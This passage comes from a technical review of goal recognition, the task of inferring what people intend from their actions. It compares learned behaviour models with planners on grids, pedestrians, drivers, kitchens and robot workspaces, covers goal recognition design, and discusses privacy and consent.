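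The researchers gave the program 8,000 grids and what the actor would do in each. In one version, they also supplied the rewards for 7,000 grids. The program used these to train a neural network to imitate the actor's planning, then inferred the rewards in the other 1,000. In the other version, they supplied none of the rewards. The program started with a network trained to plan optimally, then adjusted the network and its estimates of the rewards together.

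The researchers scored each inference by planning the best route for the inferred rewards and measuring what share of the maximum true reward that route collected. The table shows the average scores for the six actors without noise, the six noisy actors and all 12.

| How the program modelled the actor | Without noise | Noisy | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned, with some rewards known | 86.6% | 92.5% | 89.5% |
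| Learned, with no rewards known | 87.0% | 85.8% | 86.4% |
| Assumed Boltzmann rationality | 74.6% | 84.8% | 79.7% |
| Assumed optimal behaviour | 86.6% | 47.4% | 67.0% |
| Assumed optimal behaviour, with a near-exact planner instead of a network | 95.8% | 48.1% | 71.9% |

Learning did best overall, but its advantage came mainly from the noisy actors. Most of the actors without noise had a systematic bias, which learning should help with, yet assuming they were optimal worked just as well. Shah and colleagues suggest this is because most actors eventually reached the most valuable cell, which was enough to identify it. A goal recogniser has to identify the goal before the actor reaches it, so these results may understate how much biases matter early on.

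The table also shows that, for actors without noise, the near-exact planner did about nine percentage points better than either learning method, even though it did not match how most of them behaved. Shah and colleagues concluded that errors in the network's planning outweighed the benefit of learning the biases. Newer networks may plan better.

Without known rewards, the program depended on its optimal starting point. When the researchers started from an untrained network, acting on the inferred rewards collected only 2.6% of the maximum reward. The network could predict the actor's behaviour well while being almost completely wrong about what the actor wanted, which is the problem Armstrong and Mindermann described.

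Collecting this much data from people would be difficult. Each example gave the actor's choice in every open cell, and at least half of the 196 cells were open. The 7,000 grids with known rewards therefore contained at least 686,000 choices, about ten times as many as the 160 people made in the random grids.

### The average person and the person being watched

Kasumba and colleagues tested their network on people it had not been trained on, which is the right test for a recogniser that will be used on strangers, such as one in an airport. The test doesn't show how much more accurate the network would be if it had been trained on the same person it was tested on.

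A model of the average person can miss habits that help to identify a goal. Suppose half of all people start north on 90% of their walks to the shop and east on the rest, while the other half start east on 90% and north on the rest. The average model gives each direction a probability of 0.5. If everyone also starts east on half of their walks to work, this model can't use a step east to tell the two goals apart. If an observer has seen a particular woman start north on two earlier walks to the shop, there is a 99% chance that she belongs to the first group. When she later steps east, the probability that she is going to work is 0.82, assuming the shop and work were equally likely beforehand.

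Two labelled walks are enough here because data from other people has already established the two groups. Without that data, learning her habits would take many more. Carroll and colleagues suggest a similar approach, training several models on different people and choosing the one that best fits whoever is playing, but they did not test it. Models trained on pooled data can miss some of the variety among people. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) compared cloned players with Carroll and colleagues' recordings of people in three kitchens, and found that the cloned players did not cover the full range of ways that two people divided the work.

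The identification problem also affects *Boltzmann State-Dependent Rationality*, which proposes learning where each person tends to make mistakes. Its formula multiplies the numbers that describe what someone wants by the numbers that describe where they are careful, so with data from one person the two sets could be swapped without changing any prediction. The proposal therefore uses data from several people and assumes that they all want the same thing. It would use Overcooked recordings of 88 identifiable people, with up to eight games each. Its planned test of goal recognition still lacks human data, and these recordings can't supply it because the players all had the same goal.

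People's behaviour also changes over time, so a model that relies on a person's habits needs recent records and should give them more weight than older ones. *CoGrid & the Multi-User Gymnasium* (2026) followed Overcooked players over repeated games. Pairs of people gradually improved as they learned to coordinate. When people played with an AI partner, the team's score stayed about the same, but the human made a growing share of the deliveries. A model trained on the first few games would increasingly underestimate how often the human was about to deliver a dish, and collecting more early games wouldn't fix this.

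### Privacy and consent

The most useful records also reveal the most about a person. To learn one person's habits, an observer needs to know who the person is, where they went and what they wanted, usually over many days. A goal recogniser trained on these records can then reveal plans the person never chose to share.

Researchers can avoid collecting the most sensitive information by inventing it. Veerabadran and colleagues wanted their test to include people's calendars, messages and search histories, but had language models write them so that participants didn't have to hand over their own. But the clues are then invented too. One message asks whether someone has been fed, because the script needed a clue about feeding. Real messages are messier, so a model trained on invented ones might not learn which real messages matter.

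Researchers can practically obtain consent in a laboratory or an office, where they can explain the study to everyone they record, but this is much harder at a road junction. Anschel and Keren warn that someone could use their method for surveillance by applying it to recordings of passers-by, and call for consent frameworks for the data that train such models. Elhadad and colleagues recommend collecting and keeping as little sensitive data as possible, and letting people contest or override the goals a system infers.

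Keeping less data makes rare habits harder to learn, since they may appear only once in months of recordings. The loss is smaller for habits that change, because old records of them become misleading anyway. Asking for consent can also skew the data. If people with unusual routines are more likely to refuse, the data will underrepresent the people whose behaviour the model is most likely to misinterpret.

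## What carries over to new environments

A model learned from recordings is more useful if it also works in places without recordings. Whether it does depends on what has changed. The layout may be new but of a familiar kind, such as another junction or kitchen. The place may be familiar but a goal may be new, such as a recipe just added to the cookbook. Or the possible actions or their effects may be different, as when a recogniser built for kitchens is used in a workshop.

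A planner can handle a new layout, such as the hospital's new wing, as soon as it has the map. For a new goal, it has to compute a few more plans. New rules take more work because someone has to describe what each action does, but nobody has to collect recordings. The assumption that people act efficiently carries over in every case, whether or not it is true in the new environment.

A behaviour model can handle a new layout only if it receives a description of that layout and its training data covered many others. To handle a new goal, it needs a description that relates the goal to familiar ones. A position on a map does this because walks to nearby destinations are similar, but a label such as "goal 7" does not. If the rules change, the model usually needs new recordings of people, because data on how people cook contain little about how they use a lathe. The Boltzmann policy distribution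 does not need recordings, but it needs a simulator of each new environment and must be trained again there.

A direct classifier usually has one output per goal, so engineers must add an output and retrain it before it can recognise a new goal. It can also be wrong about old goals in a new layout. If the man at the street corner moves to a town where the library is on the left, a classifier trained on his old walks will still treat a left turn as a sign of the café.

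### Layouts that were not in training

In the fixed grid that Elhadad and colleagues used, a policy trained for one goal can learn "in this cell, go north" without learning that north leads around the obstacle. Such a policy would keep the same route if someone moved the obstacle.

The network that Kasumba and colleagues trained on random grids takes the whole layout as input. A rule such as "in this cell, go north" would have been wrong in many of its training games, so training favoured rules about where the goal and the blocked cells are relative to the player. The test games were probably on new grids, because so many layouts are possible, and the network still predicted most moves correctly.

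Giving a network the layout of a map doesn't help it on new maps if it trains on only one. Duhamel, Maynard and Kabanza (2020), in *A Transfer Learning Method for Goal Recognition Exploiting Cross-Domain Spatial Features*, gave a network a picture of a map showing the walls, the start, ten possible goals and the path so far. They trained it on 16,000 examples from one map from the game StarCraft, then tested it on five other maps, where it did no better than chance.

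They then kept the network's early layers, which respond to general features such as walls and the edges of open areas, and retrained the later ones on a few examples from each new map. With five examples per goal at each of four stages of the path, or 200 in all, the network was almost as accurate as one fully trained on the new map. Retraining nearly all the layers on so few examples worked poorly.

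The initial failure on the new map is weaker evidence than it seems that the network couldn't handle a new layout. The network had one output for each of the ten goals, but the picture marked all ten the same way, so nothing showed which goal on the new map belonged to which output. Even a network that had learned how people move on any map would have had to guess until the retraining examples supplied this link. The paths also came from a planning program that sometimes took a poor step, rather than from people, so the experiment doesn't show whether human habits carry over.

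### Learning what people find costly

Another way to handle new layouts is to learn what people like and dislike walking past, then use a planner to apply those preferences to a new map. In *Planning-based Prediction for Pedestrians*, Ziebart, Ratliff and colleagues (2009) assumed that people move efficiently towards their destinations, and learned from observed walkers how strongly people avoid each feature of the environment.

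Suppose the man who likes the canal can take a direct route of ten blocks to the library or a canal route of twelve, six of them beside the water. If a block beside water counts as half a block to him, the canal route counts as 9 blocks and the direct route as 10. With a β of 1.39, Boltzmann rationality gives the canal route a probability of 0.80, which matches the eight in ten trips he makes that way. In a new town, he chooses between a direct route of eight blocks and a river route of nine, four of them beside the water. The river route counts as 7 blocks, again one fewer than the direct route, so the model gives it a probability of 0.80 even though nobody has recorded him there. A model that had learned only how often he turns left at the old corner would have no basis for predicting his route in the new town.

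This works only if the designer includes "beside water" among the features. It also keeps the assumption that the person acts efficiently given his own preferences, so it can't represent someone who takes the long way because they are lost.

Kitani, Ziebart and colleagues (2012), in *Activity Forecasting*, tested the idea on 92 videos of real pedestrians from two outdoor scenes. A program labelled each part of the scene as, for example, grass, pavement or car, and the model learned a cost for each label and for being near it. It learned that people prefer the pavement to a car park, even when cutting across the car park is shorter. To infer where someone is going, it uses

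P(goal | observations) ∝ exp(V′(goal) − V(goal)) × P(goal)

Here V(goal) combines the costs of all routes to the goal, giving the most weight to the lowest-cost routes, and is higher when the goal can be reached at lower cost. V′(goal) is the same quantity after accounting for the observations. The formula resembles the cost-difference method, but it uses costs learned from human behaviour and includes every route instead of only the best one.

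To test transfer, Kitani and colleagues trained the model in one scene and measured how far its predicted paths were from real ones in the other. In the first scene, the average distance was 9.9 pixels for a model trained there and 10.4 for one trained in the second. In the second scene, it was 9.0 for the model trained there and 7.5 for the one trained in the first, probably because the first scene had more training data. These figures measure only path prediction, and the test seems to have given the model each person's destination. The researchers showed only examples of the model inferring destinations in a new scene.

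Shen, Habibi and How (2018), in *Transferable Pedestrian Motion Prediction Models at Intersections*, included inferred goals in their test, which used recordings of pedestrians at three intersections in Cambridge, Massachusetts. They explain that a model that predicts someone's velocity from their map coordinates will reproduce the paths of the old intersection at the new one, even if these lead through a building. They instead used features such as distance to the kerb and type of ground, which mean the same thing everywhere.

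Their model watched each person for 2.5 seconds, inferred probabilities for several possible goals and predicted the next five seconds of the path. The table shows the average error in metres for this model and for an earlier method that learned path shapes at the intersection where it was tested.

| Tested at | Trained at A | Trained at B | Trained at C | Earlier method, trained locally |
|---|---|---|---|---|
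| A | 1.44 | 1.36 | 1.67 | 2.44 |
| B | 0.87 | 0.84 | 1.07 | 1.03 |
| C | 1.70 | 1.67 | 2.03 | 3.60 |

The model trained at intersection B was the most accurate at all three intersections, and the one trained at C was the least accurate, even at C. The quality of the recordings therefore mattered more than whether they were local. Shen and colleagues suggest that pedestrians at B kept more strictly to pavements and crossings. In five of the six tests at a new intersection, the model also beat the earlier method trained at that intersection. With only 20 to 32 test walks at each intersection, the small differences between training sites could be due to chance.

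What the model learned about how people walk carried over to new intersections, but the researchers had to mark the possible goals at each one by hand. They also scored only the predicted paths, and a model can predict five seconds of walking well while confusing two exits that lie in the same direction.

They also describe how a learned cost can mislead an observer. If each type of ground has a fixed cost, the lowest-cost routes are straight lines with sharp corners, but real pedestrians walk in curves. The start of a curved path towards one exit can then match the lowest-cost route to another, and Bayes' rule assigns a high probability to the wrong exit. To reduce this problem, they added a penalty for sharp turns and let the cost of each spot depend on its surroundings.

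### Drivers at an unfamiliar roundabout

Research on drivers comes closer to testing goal recognition itself at an unseen place. In *GRIT*, Brewitt, Gyevnar and colleagues (2021) trained small decision trees on recordings of real traffic at three junctions and a roundabout in Germany. Each tree checks features such as whether a car is in the correct lane for an exit, then outputs the likelihood of that exit for use in Bayes' rule. The researchers trained separate trees for each exit, so the trees could not be used at a new junction, and tested them on other recordings from the same places.

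An LSTM was the most accurate overall, and the trees matched it at two of the four places. Both did better than IGP2, a planning-based recogniser that scores each exit by how inefficient the driver's movements so far would be for reaching it. In 1% to 10% of samples, depending on the place, IGP2 found no plan to the driver's true exit and so gave it a probability of zero. A planner can therefore fail even on a familiar map if its model leaves out something drivers do.

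*Verifiable Goal Recognition for Autonomous Driving with Occlusions* (2022) describes a successor called OGRIT, which trains one tree for each type of goal, such as "exit left" or "leave the roundabout". It can then use the same tree for any exit of that type, including exits at places that are not in the training data. The researchers trained it on seven roundabouts from one collection of recordings and tested it on a roundabout from another.

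An LSTM trained on the same data gave the true exit the highest probability overall, especially in the last 40% of each car's journey. OGRIT came second, clearly ahead of IGP2. This is good evidence that a model learned from people can beat a planner at a place missing from the model's training data, though the test covered only one new place, a roundabout like those in training.

The comparison is less fair to the planner, IGP2, than it looks. IGP2 limited drivers to a fixed set of manoeuvres and did not use the evidence in a car's first observed position, such as its lane. Its lower score may be due more to these choices than to the assumption that drivers are efficient. OGRIT used only one feature in this test, the car's angle to the exit, which the researchers picked because it generalised well. If they used the test roundabout to pick it, OGRIT's score is somewhat inflated.

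Other features were useful only locally. At the test roundabout, drivers rarely take the first exit because slip roads let them bypass the roundabout. Knowing the number of each exit helped a great deal there when the researchers trained and tested at the same places. But a tree that learned to rule out first exits would make bad mistakes at a roundabout without slip roads.

How much structure a model has can also affect how badly it fails. *Efficient Sampling-Based Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Application to Autonomous Driving* (2020) trained models to predict the paths, rather than the goals, of cars merging at a roundabout, then tested them on merges with different road structures. When other cars did not affect the driver, the error of the paper's method, which learns a reward and plans with it, rose from 0.21 to 0.74 metres on the new roads. A neural-network method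 was much worse even before the road changed, and its error rose from 3.73 to 46.70 metres.

### Goals that were not in training

A classifier that breaks goals into parts doesn't need a separate output for every goal. GRNet, the system in *Goal Recognition as a Deep Learning Task*, treats a goal as a set of facts, such as "block F is on block C". A domain with up to 22 blocks has 506 possible facts, and a recurrent network gives each one a score between 0 and 1. GRNet then adds up the scores of the facts in each candidate goal and picks the goal with the highest total.

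In one example, someone picks up block C, stacks it on B and then picks up F. The network gives "C is on B" a score of 1.000 and "F is on C" a score of 0.017, so a goal made up of these two facts scores their sum, 1.017. A rival goal whose facts score 0.000 and 0.003 gets 0.003. Someone can add a new goal without retraining the network, as long as its facts are among the 506. One weakness of adding scores is that a long list of doubtful facts can outscore a short list of likely ones, as when four facts at 0.5 beat two at 0.9.

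The classifiers that recognised delivery goals from varied starting positions still had a fixed list of goals. GRNet needs only one network per domain, trained on 55,000 pairs of action sequences and goals. The researchers compared it with a landmark-based recogniser on new problems. Most had 6 to 12 candidate goals, or about 20 in the blocks domain. The table gives the percentage of goals each recogniser identified from a random 30%, 50% and 70% of the actions.

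| Domain | Landmarks | GRNet |
|---|---|---|
| Stacking blocks | 39, 53, 76 | 53, 69, 83 |
| Depots | 46, 65, 82 | 61, 76, 86 |
| Drivers and trucks | 44, 62, 80 | 61, 75, 84 |
| Logistics | 50, 68, 83 | 66, 79, 87 |
| Satellites | 69, 83, 90 | 72, 84, 94 |
| Air travel | 48, 69, 87 | 77, 90, 96 |

GRNet outperformed the landmark recogniser everywhere, most clearly when few actions had been observed, even though the landmark recogniser got credit whenever the true goal was among its tied answers. GRNet was also faster, taking 0.06 seconds per problem compared with 1.16 seconds for the landmark recogniser.

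Planners generated all of these data, and it would be hard to collect as much from people. In the satellite domain, accuracy was below 40% when GRNet was trained on 11,000 examples, a fifth of the full set. GRNet also can't handle actions or facts missing from its training data. It has no input or output for a 23rd block, for example, and a new set of rules would require a new network.

The goals a kitchen robot has to recognise may change every week. *Online Dynamic Goal Recognition in Gym Environments* (2025) describes a version of the problem in which the observer receives the environment first, then a set of goals, and then the actions, and the set of goals can change at any time. The time a recogniser takes to adapt to new goals then matters as well as its accuracy.

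*GRAML* (Shamir and Mirsky, 2025) trains a network to judge whether two action sequences lead to the same goal. The network turns each sequence into a list of numbers. If the differences between two lists add up to d, the similarity of the sequences is exp(−d), which is 1 for identical lists and falls towards 0 as d grows. GRAML can add a new goal from a single example of someone pursuing it. It then compares the actions it observes with the examples for each goal and picks the goal with the most similar example. In principle, a kitchen robot could add a recipe after watching one person cook it.

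The actors were simulated agents trained by reinforcement learning. On small grids, GRAML scored slightly lower at every level of observation than GRAQL, which learns a new policy for every goal. For example, given a random half of the actions, GRAML was right 77% of the time and GRAQL 81%. In mazes, GRAML scored lower than DRACO in five of seven settings. In a parking task, GRAML scored 88% given a random 70% of the actions, much higher than the 66% for a version of DRACO with a single policy for all goals.

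GRAML's main advantage is speed. It adapted to new goals in no more than 87 seconds, while competing methods exceeded a two-hour limit. The 87-second figure excludes the time to get an example when someone supplies one. Generating the example with a planner instead takes about 75 seconds per goal.

With people, a single example would also include the quirks of whoever provided it. If the first person to make the new salad happens to empty the dishwasher beforehand, the robot may treat emptying the dishwasher as a sign that someone is making the salad. The simulations partly address this, because the agents that supplied the examples had learned in a different way from the agents being observed. However, both kinds of agent had learned to reach their goals efficiently, so their differences may be smaller than those between people.

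Another solution is to train one policy that takes any goal as an input. *General Dynamic Goal Recognition* (Elhadad and Mirsky, 2025) does this for a maze with four rooms, where a goal can be any point on the floor. After about two million training updates, the policy was close to optimal for every goal. Training a policy for just one goal took 200,000 to 300,000 updates in one run and had not succeeded after two million in another. Based on the successful run, the shared policy takes fewer updates than separate policies once there are more than about seven to ten goals. The paper reports results for training but not for recognition. The policy also learns from reward, so it carries over an efficient way to reach new goals rather than a human way. Elhadad and Mirsky also define a harder problem in which both the goals and the domain change, but they did not test it.

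### Plans that share one planner's habits

GRNet's results raise the question of whether a recogniser has learned about goals or about the program that generated its training data. If a planner always stacks blocks from left to right, a network can learn to rely on that order and then fail with anyone who stacks them differently. The researchers partly checked for this by taking half of the test plans from a planner that had not produced any training data, and accuracy was very similar for both planners' plans. However, both planners search using rules of thumb, so their plans may share some patterns.

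*Removing Planner Bias in Goal Recognition Through Multi-Plan Dataset Generation* argues that most test data have this weakness because they contain one planner's solution for each goal. It used the SymK planner to find five different plans for each goal, then hid some actions in each plan. In one example, a landmark-based recogniser was given half the actions from five plans for building the same stack and identified the stack from only one of the plans.

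The study counts a goal as recognised only if the recogniser identifies it from at least a chosen number of the five plans. When the recogniser saw a tenth of the actions, accuracy fell from 89% if one success was enough to 76% if it had to succeed on all five plans. These figures overstate how well it identifies goals, because accuracy also gives credit for every wrong goal it rejects. With 20 candidates, naming one wrong goal instead of the right one still scores 90%. The share of the recogniser's answers that were correct fell much further, from 57% to 13%.

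The researchers attribute the fall to planner bias, but requiring more successes would lower the score on any data. A fairer comparison uses accuracy on a single plan, which we can estimate by averaging the results for one to five required successes. (A recogniser that succeeds on three of five plans passes three of these five tests, so its average is three-fifths.) This accuracy is about 82% with a tenth of the actions observed and 96% with half of them. The researchers report 85% and 95% on the older data, so the new plans were hardly any more difficult. They also say the older data show no decline at low levels of observation, but their own figures show one.

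The study shows that the recogniser is inconsistent, since it often recognises a goal from one good plan and misses it from another. This matters for recognising people's goals, because people reach the same goal in different ways. The recogniser in the study is landmark-based and doesn't learn from example plans, so the study can't show how much a trained recogniser depends on the planner that produced its training plans. Running GRNet on the five-plan data would test this better, and using recordings of people would be better still.

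### Language models and new rules

Language models could be the most flexible recognisers, because they can work from a description of rules they were never trained to use. Gusmão and colleagues tested this with OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-5.4 and GPT-OSS-20B and Alibaba's Qwen 3.5-9B. The prompt contained the rules of the domain, the starting state, the candidate goals and the observed actions, but no solved examples. The table shows how often the true goal was among the top answers when the models were given a tenth of the actions and when they were given all of them.

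| Domain | Goals | Landmarks | GPT-OSS | GPT-5.4 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Campus | 2 | 87, 100 | 93, 87 | 93, 100 | 100, 100 |
| Stacking blocks | 20 | 44, 100 | 63, 99 | 53, 77 | 44, 41 |
| Drivers and trucks | 7 | 45, 100 | 65, 100 | 44, 96 | 45, 46 |
| Dock robots | 7 | 38, 93 | 74, 93 | 25, 54 | 36, 25 |

GPT-4o's perfect score in the campus domain means little, because it usually named both goals when shown a tenth of the actions. GPT-OSS's early lead also came partly from tied answers. The dock domain, where plans averaged 52 actions, was the hardest for GPT-5.4 and GPT-4o. Qwen rarely gave a usable answer and often returned nothing.

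Some of these failures may come from the prompt. It didn't explain that actions could be missing, so a sequence in which someone stacks a block they never picked up looked impossible. Qwen sometimes refused to answer for this reason, and GPT-OSS once gave every goal the same score. The prompt also required the models to give their scores before explaining them. A better prompt or a newer model would probably improve the results, but they already show that a language model can recognise goals in a domain without training for it. Someone still has to write down the rules, as they would for a planner.

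The test doesn't show whether knowledge of human habits from text can replace recordings of behaviour, because its plans came from planning programs. Knowing how people usually cook or walk to work doesn't help predict how a planner stacks blocks. The test of language models on novices using Photoshop and Excel is more relevant because the users were real people. But it included no model trained on recordings of similar users for comparison, so it doesn't show how much such recordings would help.

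Text is also more likely to contain common habits than personal ones. A language model may have learned that many people enjoy walking through parks, and could use this in a city where nobody has collected any data. It can't infer that one woman starts nine of her ten walks to the shop by going through a park unless someone includes her earlier walks in the prompt.

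## Using a learned model to make goals show sooner

Even with a model of someone's habits, a recogniser can't distinguish between two goals while the person would act the same way for both. Goal recognition design changes the environment so that people reveal their goals earlier, for example by closing a path or moving an object. Yeoh Lab's *Goal Recognition*, an overview of the lab's projects, gives the example of a tutoring program that changes its questions so that pupils' misunderstandings show sooner.

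A designer has to predict how people will act in a layout that doesn't exist yet. A better model of people should therefore lead to a better layout, which makes design a practical test of learned behaviour models.

*Goal Recognition Design* (Keren, Gal and Karpas, 2014) introduced the problem and a way to measure it. Worst-case distinctiveness, or wcd, is the largest number of steps an actor can take before its actions reveal its goal. For an actor that always takes a shortest path, it is the largest number of opening steps that shortest paths to two different goals share. A wcd of 0 means that the first step reveals the goal. The designer looks for the changes that lower the wcd most, within a limit on the number of changes.

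### Which cell to block

The best change depends on how the actor behaves. Suppose the man who likes the canal lives in this small town. He can move up, down, left or right, and the canal runs along the left side.

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row 4 | Café | | Library |
| Row 3 | | B | |
| Row 2 | | A | |
| Row 1 | | Start | |

Both destinations are four steps from the start. Someone who takes a shortest path can go up three times before turning left to the café or right to the library, so the wcd is 3. If the designer blocks A, the only shortest path to the café starts with a step left, and the only one to the library starts with a step right. The wcd falls to 0, and blocking any other single cell would leave it above 0.

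The man goes left and then straight up to the café. To reach the library, he also goes left, follows the canal up to row 3, crosses through B to the right-hand side and goes up. This takes him six steps instead of four. The two walks share their first three steps, so his wcd is also 3. Blocking A makes no difference because he never goes there. Blocking B closes his canal route to the library. If he then takes a shortest path there, he sets off up or right, while he still sets off left for the café, so his wcd is 0. The wcd doesn't include the loss of his canal walk to the library.

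Before researchers used learned models, they tried other ways to allow for inefficient people. *Goal Recognition Design for Non-Optimal Agents* (2015), also by Keren, Gal and Karpas, gives actors a budget for departing from the best route and accounts for every route within that budget. In one of its examples, a barrier makes people turn left or right as they enter a room. The barrier reduces the wcd to 0 for optimal actors, but helps with non-optimal actors only if their budget is less than 2. Yeoh Lab also describes a 2022 model by Wayllace and Yeoh that instead limits the number of suboptimal actions. The man's canal route contains only one such action, the first step left, because each later step is on a shortest path from his position at that point.

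The table shows the wcd in the small town for a shortest-path actor, for the man, and for an actor that may waste up to two steps in any way, including by turning back.

| Blocked | Shortest-path actor | The man | Up to two wasted steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| A | 0 | 3 | 5 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| A and B | 0 | 0 | 2 |

A designer who allows for two wasted steps can choose the right cell for the man without any recordings of him. B is the best single cell to block for an actor who may waste two steps, and blocking A is useless. But this method doesn't show that blocking B solves the problem completely for this man, because it also accounts for detours he never makes. On a larger map where only a few changes are allowed, a designer could use them on routes that nobody takes. With a learned model, the designer can focus on the detours people do make.

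### Predicting the effect of a change

Searching for the best changes is slow. A map with 100 open cells has about 75 million ways to block five of them, and the program has to recompute the actor's routes to every goal for each one. In *Data-Driven Goal Recognition Design for General Behavioral Agents*, Kasumba and colleagues avoid most of this work by training a network to predict the worst-case distinctiveness (wcd).

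They generated 150,000 random grids and computed the wcd of each for a chosen model of the actor. They trained the network on 80% of the grids and checked it on the rest. On 13-by-13 grids with optimal actors, the mean squared error was about 0.18, or a typical error of about 0.4 steps. The model of the actor can be a formula or a network trained on human behaviour, as long as it produces a route to each goal.

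To redesign a grid, the program then tries to minimise

predicted wcd + λ × (number of changes − budget)

where λ is a penalty for each change. If λ is 0.5, a change is worth making only if it lowers the predicted wcd by more than half a step. The program computes the gradient, which estimates how the result would respond to a slight change in each cell. It blocks or unblocks the cell with the most promising value, skips any change that isn't possible, and repeats the process until it finds no further improvement. Researchers can't set the budget directly with this method, so Kasumba and colleagues tried different penalties and recorded how many changes each one produced.

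A single gradient estimates the effect of changing each cell, whereas greedy search, which makes the best single change at each step, has to evaluate every possible change separately. But a gradient describes the effect of slight changes, and a cell can only be open or blocked, so the program may choose the wrong cell to change.

Kasumba and colleagues compared the methods on 200 random grids with optimal actors, where the only change allowed was blocking a cell. On six-by-six grids, all the methods lowered the wcd by similar amounts. With up to 19 changes, the gradient method took 0.2 seconds and exhaustive search, which always finds the best design, took about two seconds. On 13-by-13 grids, neither exhaustive search nor a faster version that skips unnecessary checks could finish a single layout within an hour. The gradient method lowered the wcd more than greedy search did. When many changes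 were allowed, it was also at least three times as fast as greedy search using the same network, and several orders of magnitude faster than greedy search that computed the exact wcd each time.

These times don't include preparing the networks. The researchers trained each network for one model of the actor, so switching to a new model requires computing the wcd of many thousands of grids again. That may be worthwhile for a company that generates thousands of game maps, but less so for a hospital with one building. For a single six-by-six grid, it makes more sense to wait two seconds for the guaranteed best answer.

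The method also accepts changes that earlier ones didn't, such as unblocking cells or moving the pots and ingredients in an Overcooked kitchen. It lowered the wcd for simulated short-sighted actors, who were tempted by small rewards on the way to their goals. But each simulation scored a design using the same model of the actor that had guided the design, so the results show that the program can solve the problem it was given but don't show that real people would reveal their goals sooner.

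### Testing the designs on people

To find out, Kasumba and colleagues ran a second experiment with 30 random six-by-six grids, each with two goals. They prepared four versions of every grid, with up to 20 changes in each redesigned version:

- The unchanged version kept the original layout.
- The greedy version used greedy search and the behaviour model trained on people.
- The version for optimal actors used the gradient method and assumed that people take a shortest path.
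- The version for the learned model used the gradient method and the behaviour model trained on people.

That behaviour model is the one that predicted 84% of moves by new players. Apart from the model, the last two versions use the same method for choosing changes, so comparing them shows what the model adds to the design.

The researchers recruited 200 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk and randomly assigned each to one version. Everyone played all 30 grids and saw only one goal in each, chosen at random, which they had to reach. This gives about 50 people and 1,500 games per version, with about 25 people heading for each goal in a given grid. The appendix gives 200 as the total number of people recruited, so it is unclear whether any of them had also played in the first experiment and supplied data for the behaviour model.

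The researchers used two measures. The first was the average number of actions shared by two people with different goals in the same grid. The second was how often a recogniser, using Bayes' rule with equal priors, identified the right goal from the first part of someone's actions. Designs made with the learned model had the least overlap and the highest accuracy. The paper plots the results for the four groups but doesn't state the size of the differences in the text, which makes it hard to judge how much the learned model would matter in practice.

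The accuracy result may favour the learned model, because the recogniser took its likelihoods from the same model. A design made with this model separates the routes it predicts people will take, and the recogniser relies on the same predictions. People might reveal their goals just as early in a grid designed for optimal actors, but in ways this recogniser interprets less well. Scoring every design with several recognisers, including one that assumes near-shortest paths, would show whether the advantage depends on using the same model for design and recognition.

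Overlap doesn't have this problem, since it compares people's actions without using a model. However, it can fall without making goals clearer. Suppose everybody in a grid starts by going up. Two people with different goals then always make the same first move. If instead half the people start by going up and half by going right, whatever their goal, the two make the same first move only half the time. The overlap has halved, but the first move still doesn't help to identify the goal. Measuring the overlap between people with the same goal would show this, because it would be just as low.

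The learned model probably did help, since it would be a coincidence if both flaws favoured the same designs, but how it helped is less clear. Kasumba and colleagues describe computing the wcd from one route per goal, while the original measure covers all shortest paths. If they also used one route per goal for optimal actors, their program could miss other routes that are just as short. In the small town, a program that used only routes starting with a sideways step would find a wcd of 0 and change nothing, although someone who started by going up could conceal their goal for three steps. The learned model's advantage may therefore come partly from predicting which shortest path people prefer, and not only from predicting how they waste steps. A design that covered every shortest path would have been a stronger baseline.

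Using one route per goal also limits the learned design. The design is based on what the model expects a typical person to do, so someone with a rare habit could still hide their goal for longer than the predicted wcd. Having more than two goals would cause another problem, because the researchers count only the opening actions shared by every goal. If two goals share their first five steps and a third starts with a different step, this count is 0, even though the observer can't tell the first two goals apart until the sixth step.

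A budget of 20 changes is generous for a grid of 36 cells, three of which hold the start and the goals. The program can alter about 60% of the other cells, which is enough to turn an open space into corridors. A hospital couldn't change its floor plan that much. Choosing the right cell would matter more if only one or two changes were allowed, but the experiment with people didn't test such small budgets. It also didn't measure whether the new layouts made people walk further.

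The experiment also made the observer's task easier by showing it every move, giving it both candidate goals and not requiring it to act on its answer. A robot that used these inferences to help someone would test more directly whether the design is useful.

### Arranging a workspace for a robot

Design is more practical when people work with robots, because moving a few objects on a table is much easier than moving walls. *Workspace Optimization Techniques to Improve Prediction of Human Motion During Human-Robot Collaboration* (Tung, Luebbers and colleagues, 2024) tested this with people reaching for cubes beside a robot arm. The robot had to work out which cube a person wanted so that it could pick up a different one.

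Their program tried many arrangements of the cubes and of virtual barriers, which participants saw through an augmented-reality headset. To score an arrangement, it estimated the probability of each goal from how efficient a partial path would be for reaching it. If the true goal was the most probable, the score was its probability minus that of the next most probable goal, so probabilities of 0.7 and 0.2 would score 0.5. If another goal was the most probable, the program subtracted a penalty that grew with the length of the path observed so far.

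Twelve people each made eight reaches in every arrangement. The robot's recogniser learned the typical path to each cube, and how much people varied around it, from recordings of these reaches. When it had observed less than half of a reach, it was significantly more accurate with the optimised cubes and barriers than with cubes sorted by colour and shape. People also moved more consistently. The variance in hand position was 17% lower than with the sorted cubes when the program only moved the cubes, 45% lower when it only added barriers and 61% lower when it did both. More consistent movements are easier to learn, and when the program did both, the recogniser reached about 90% accuracy using half the training data.

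In this experiment, the recogniser used the learned model, but the program that designed the layouts did not. That program approximated people's reaches by shortest paths around the barriers, and its layouts still worked with real people. This is probably because a barrier leaves few sensible ways to reach a cube, so people's preferences among them matter less. The study is good evidence for redesigning workspaces, but it doesn't show that a design needs a learned model of people.

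A second experiment gives clearer evidence of what learning adds to recognition. Twenty people played Overcooked alone in four kitchens, and the recogniser used either plain distance or a cost for each position, learned from recorded play. Learned costs improved accuracy, most of all when the recogniser had observed less than 60% of a path. However, the costs were learned and tested in the same kitchens, and the researchers don't say whether they excluded each person's paths from the data used to predict that person.

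The kitchen designed to reveal goals also performed worse than another layout at one point, about 30% of the way along a path. Tung, Luebbers and colleagues explain that their score penalises late mistakes more heavily, so the program allowed some early errors to avoid later ones. An assistant that must recognise goals early would need a different score, even with a good model of people.

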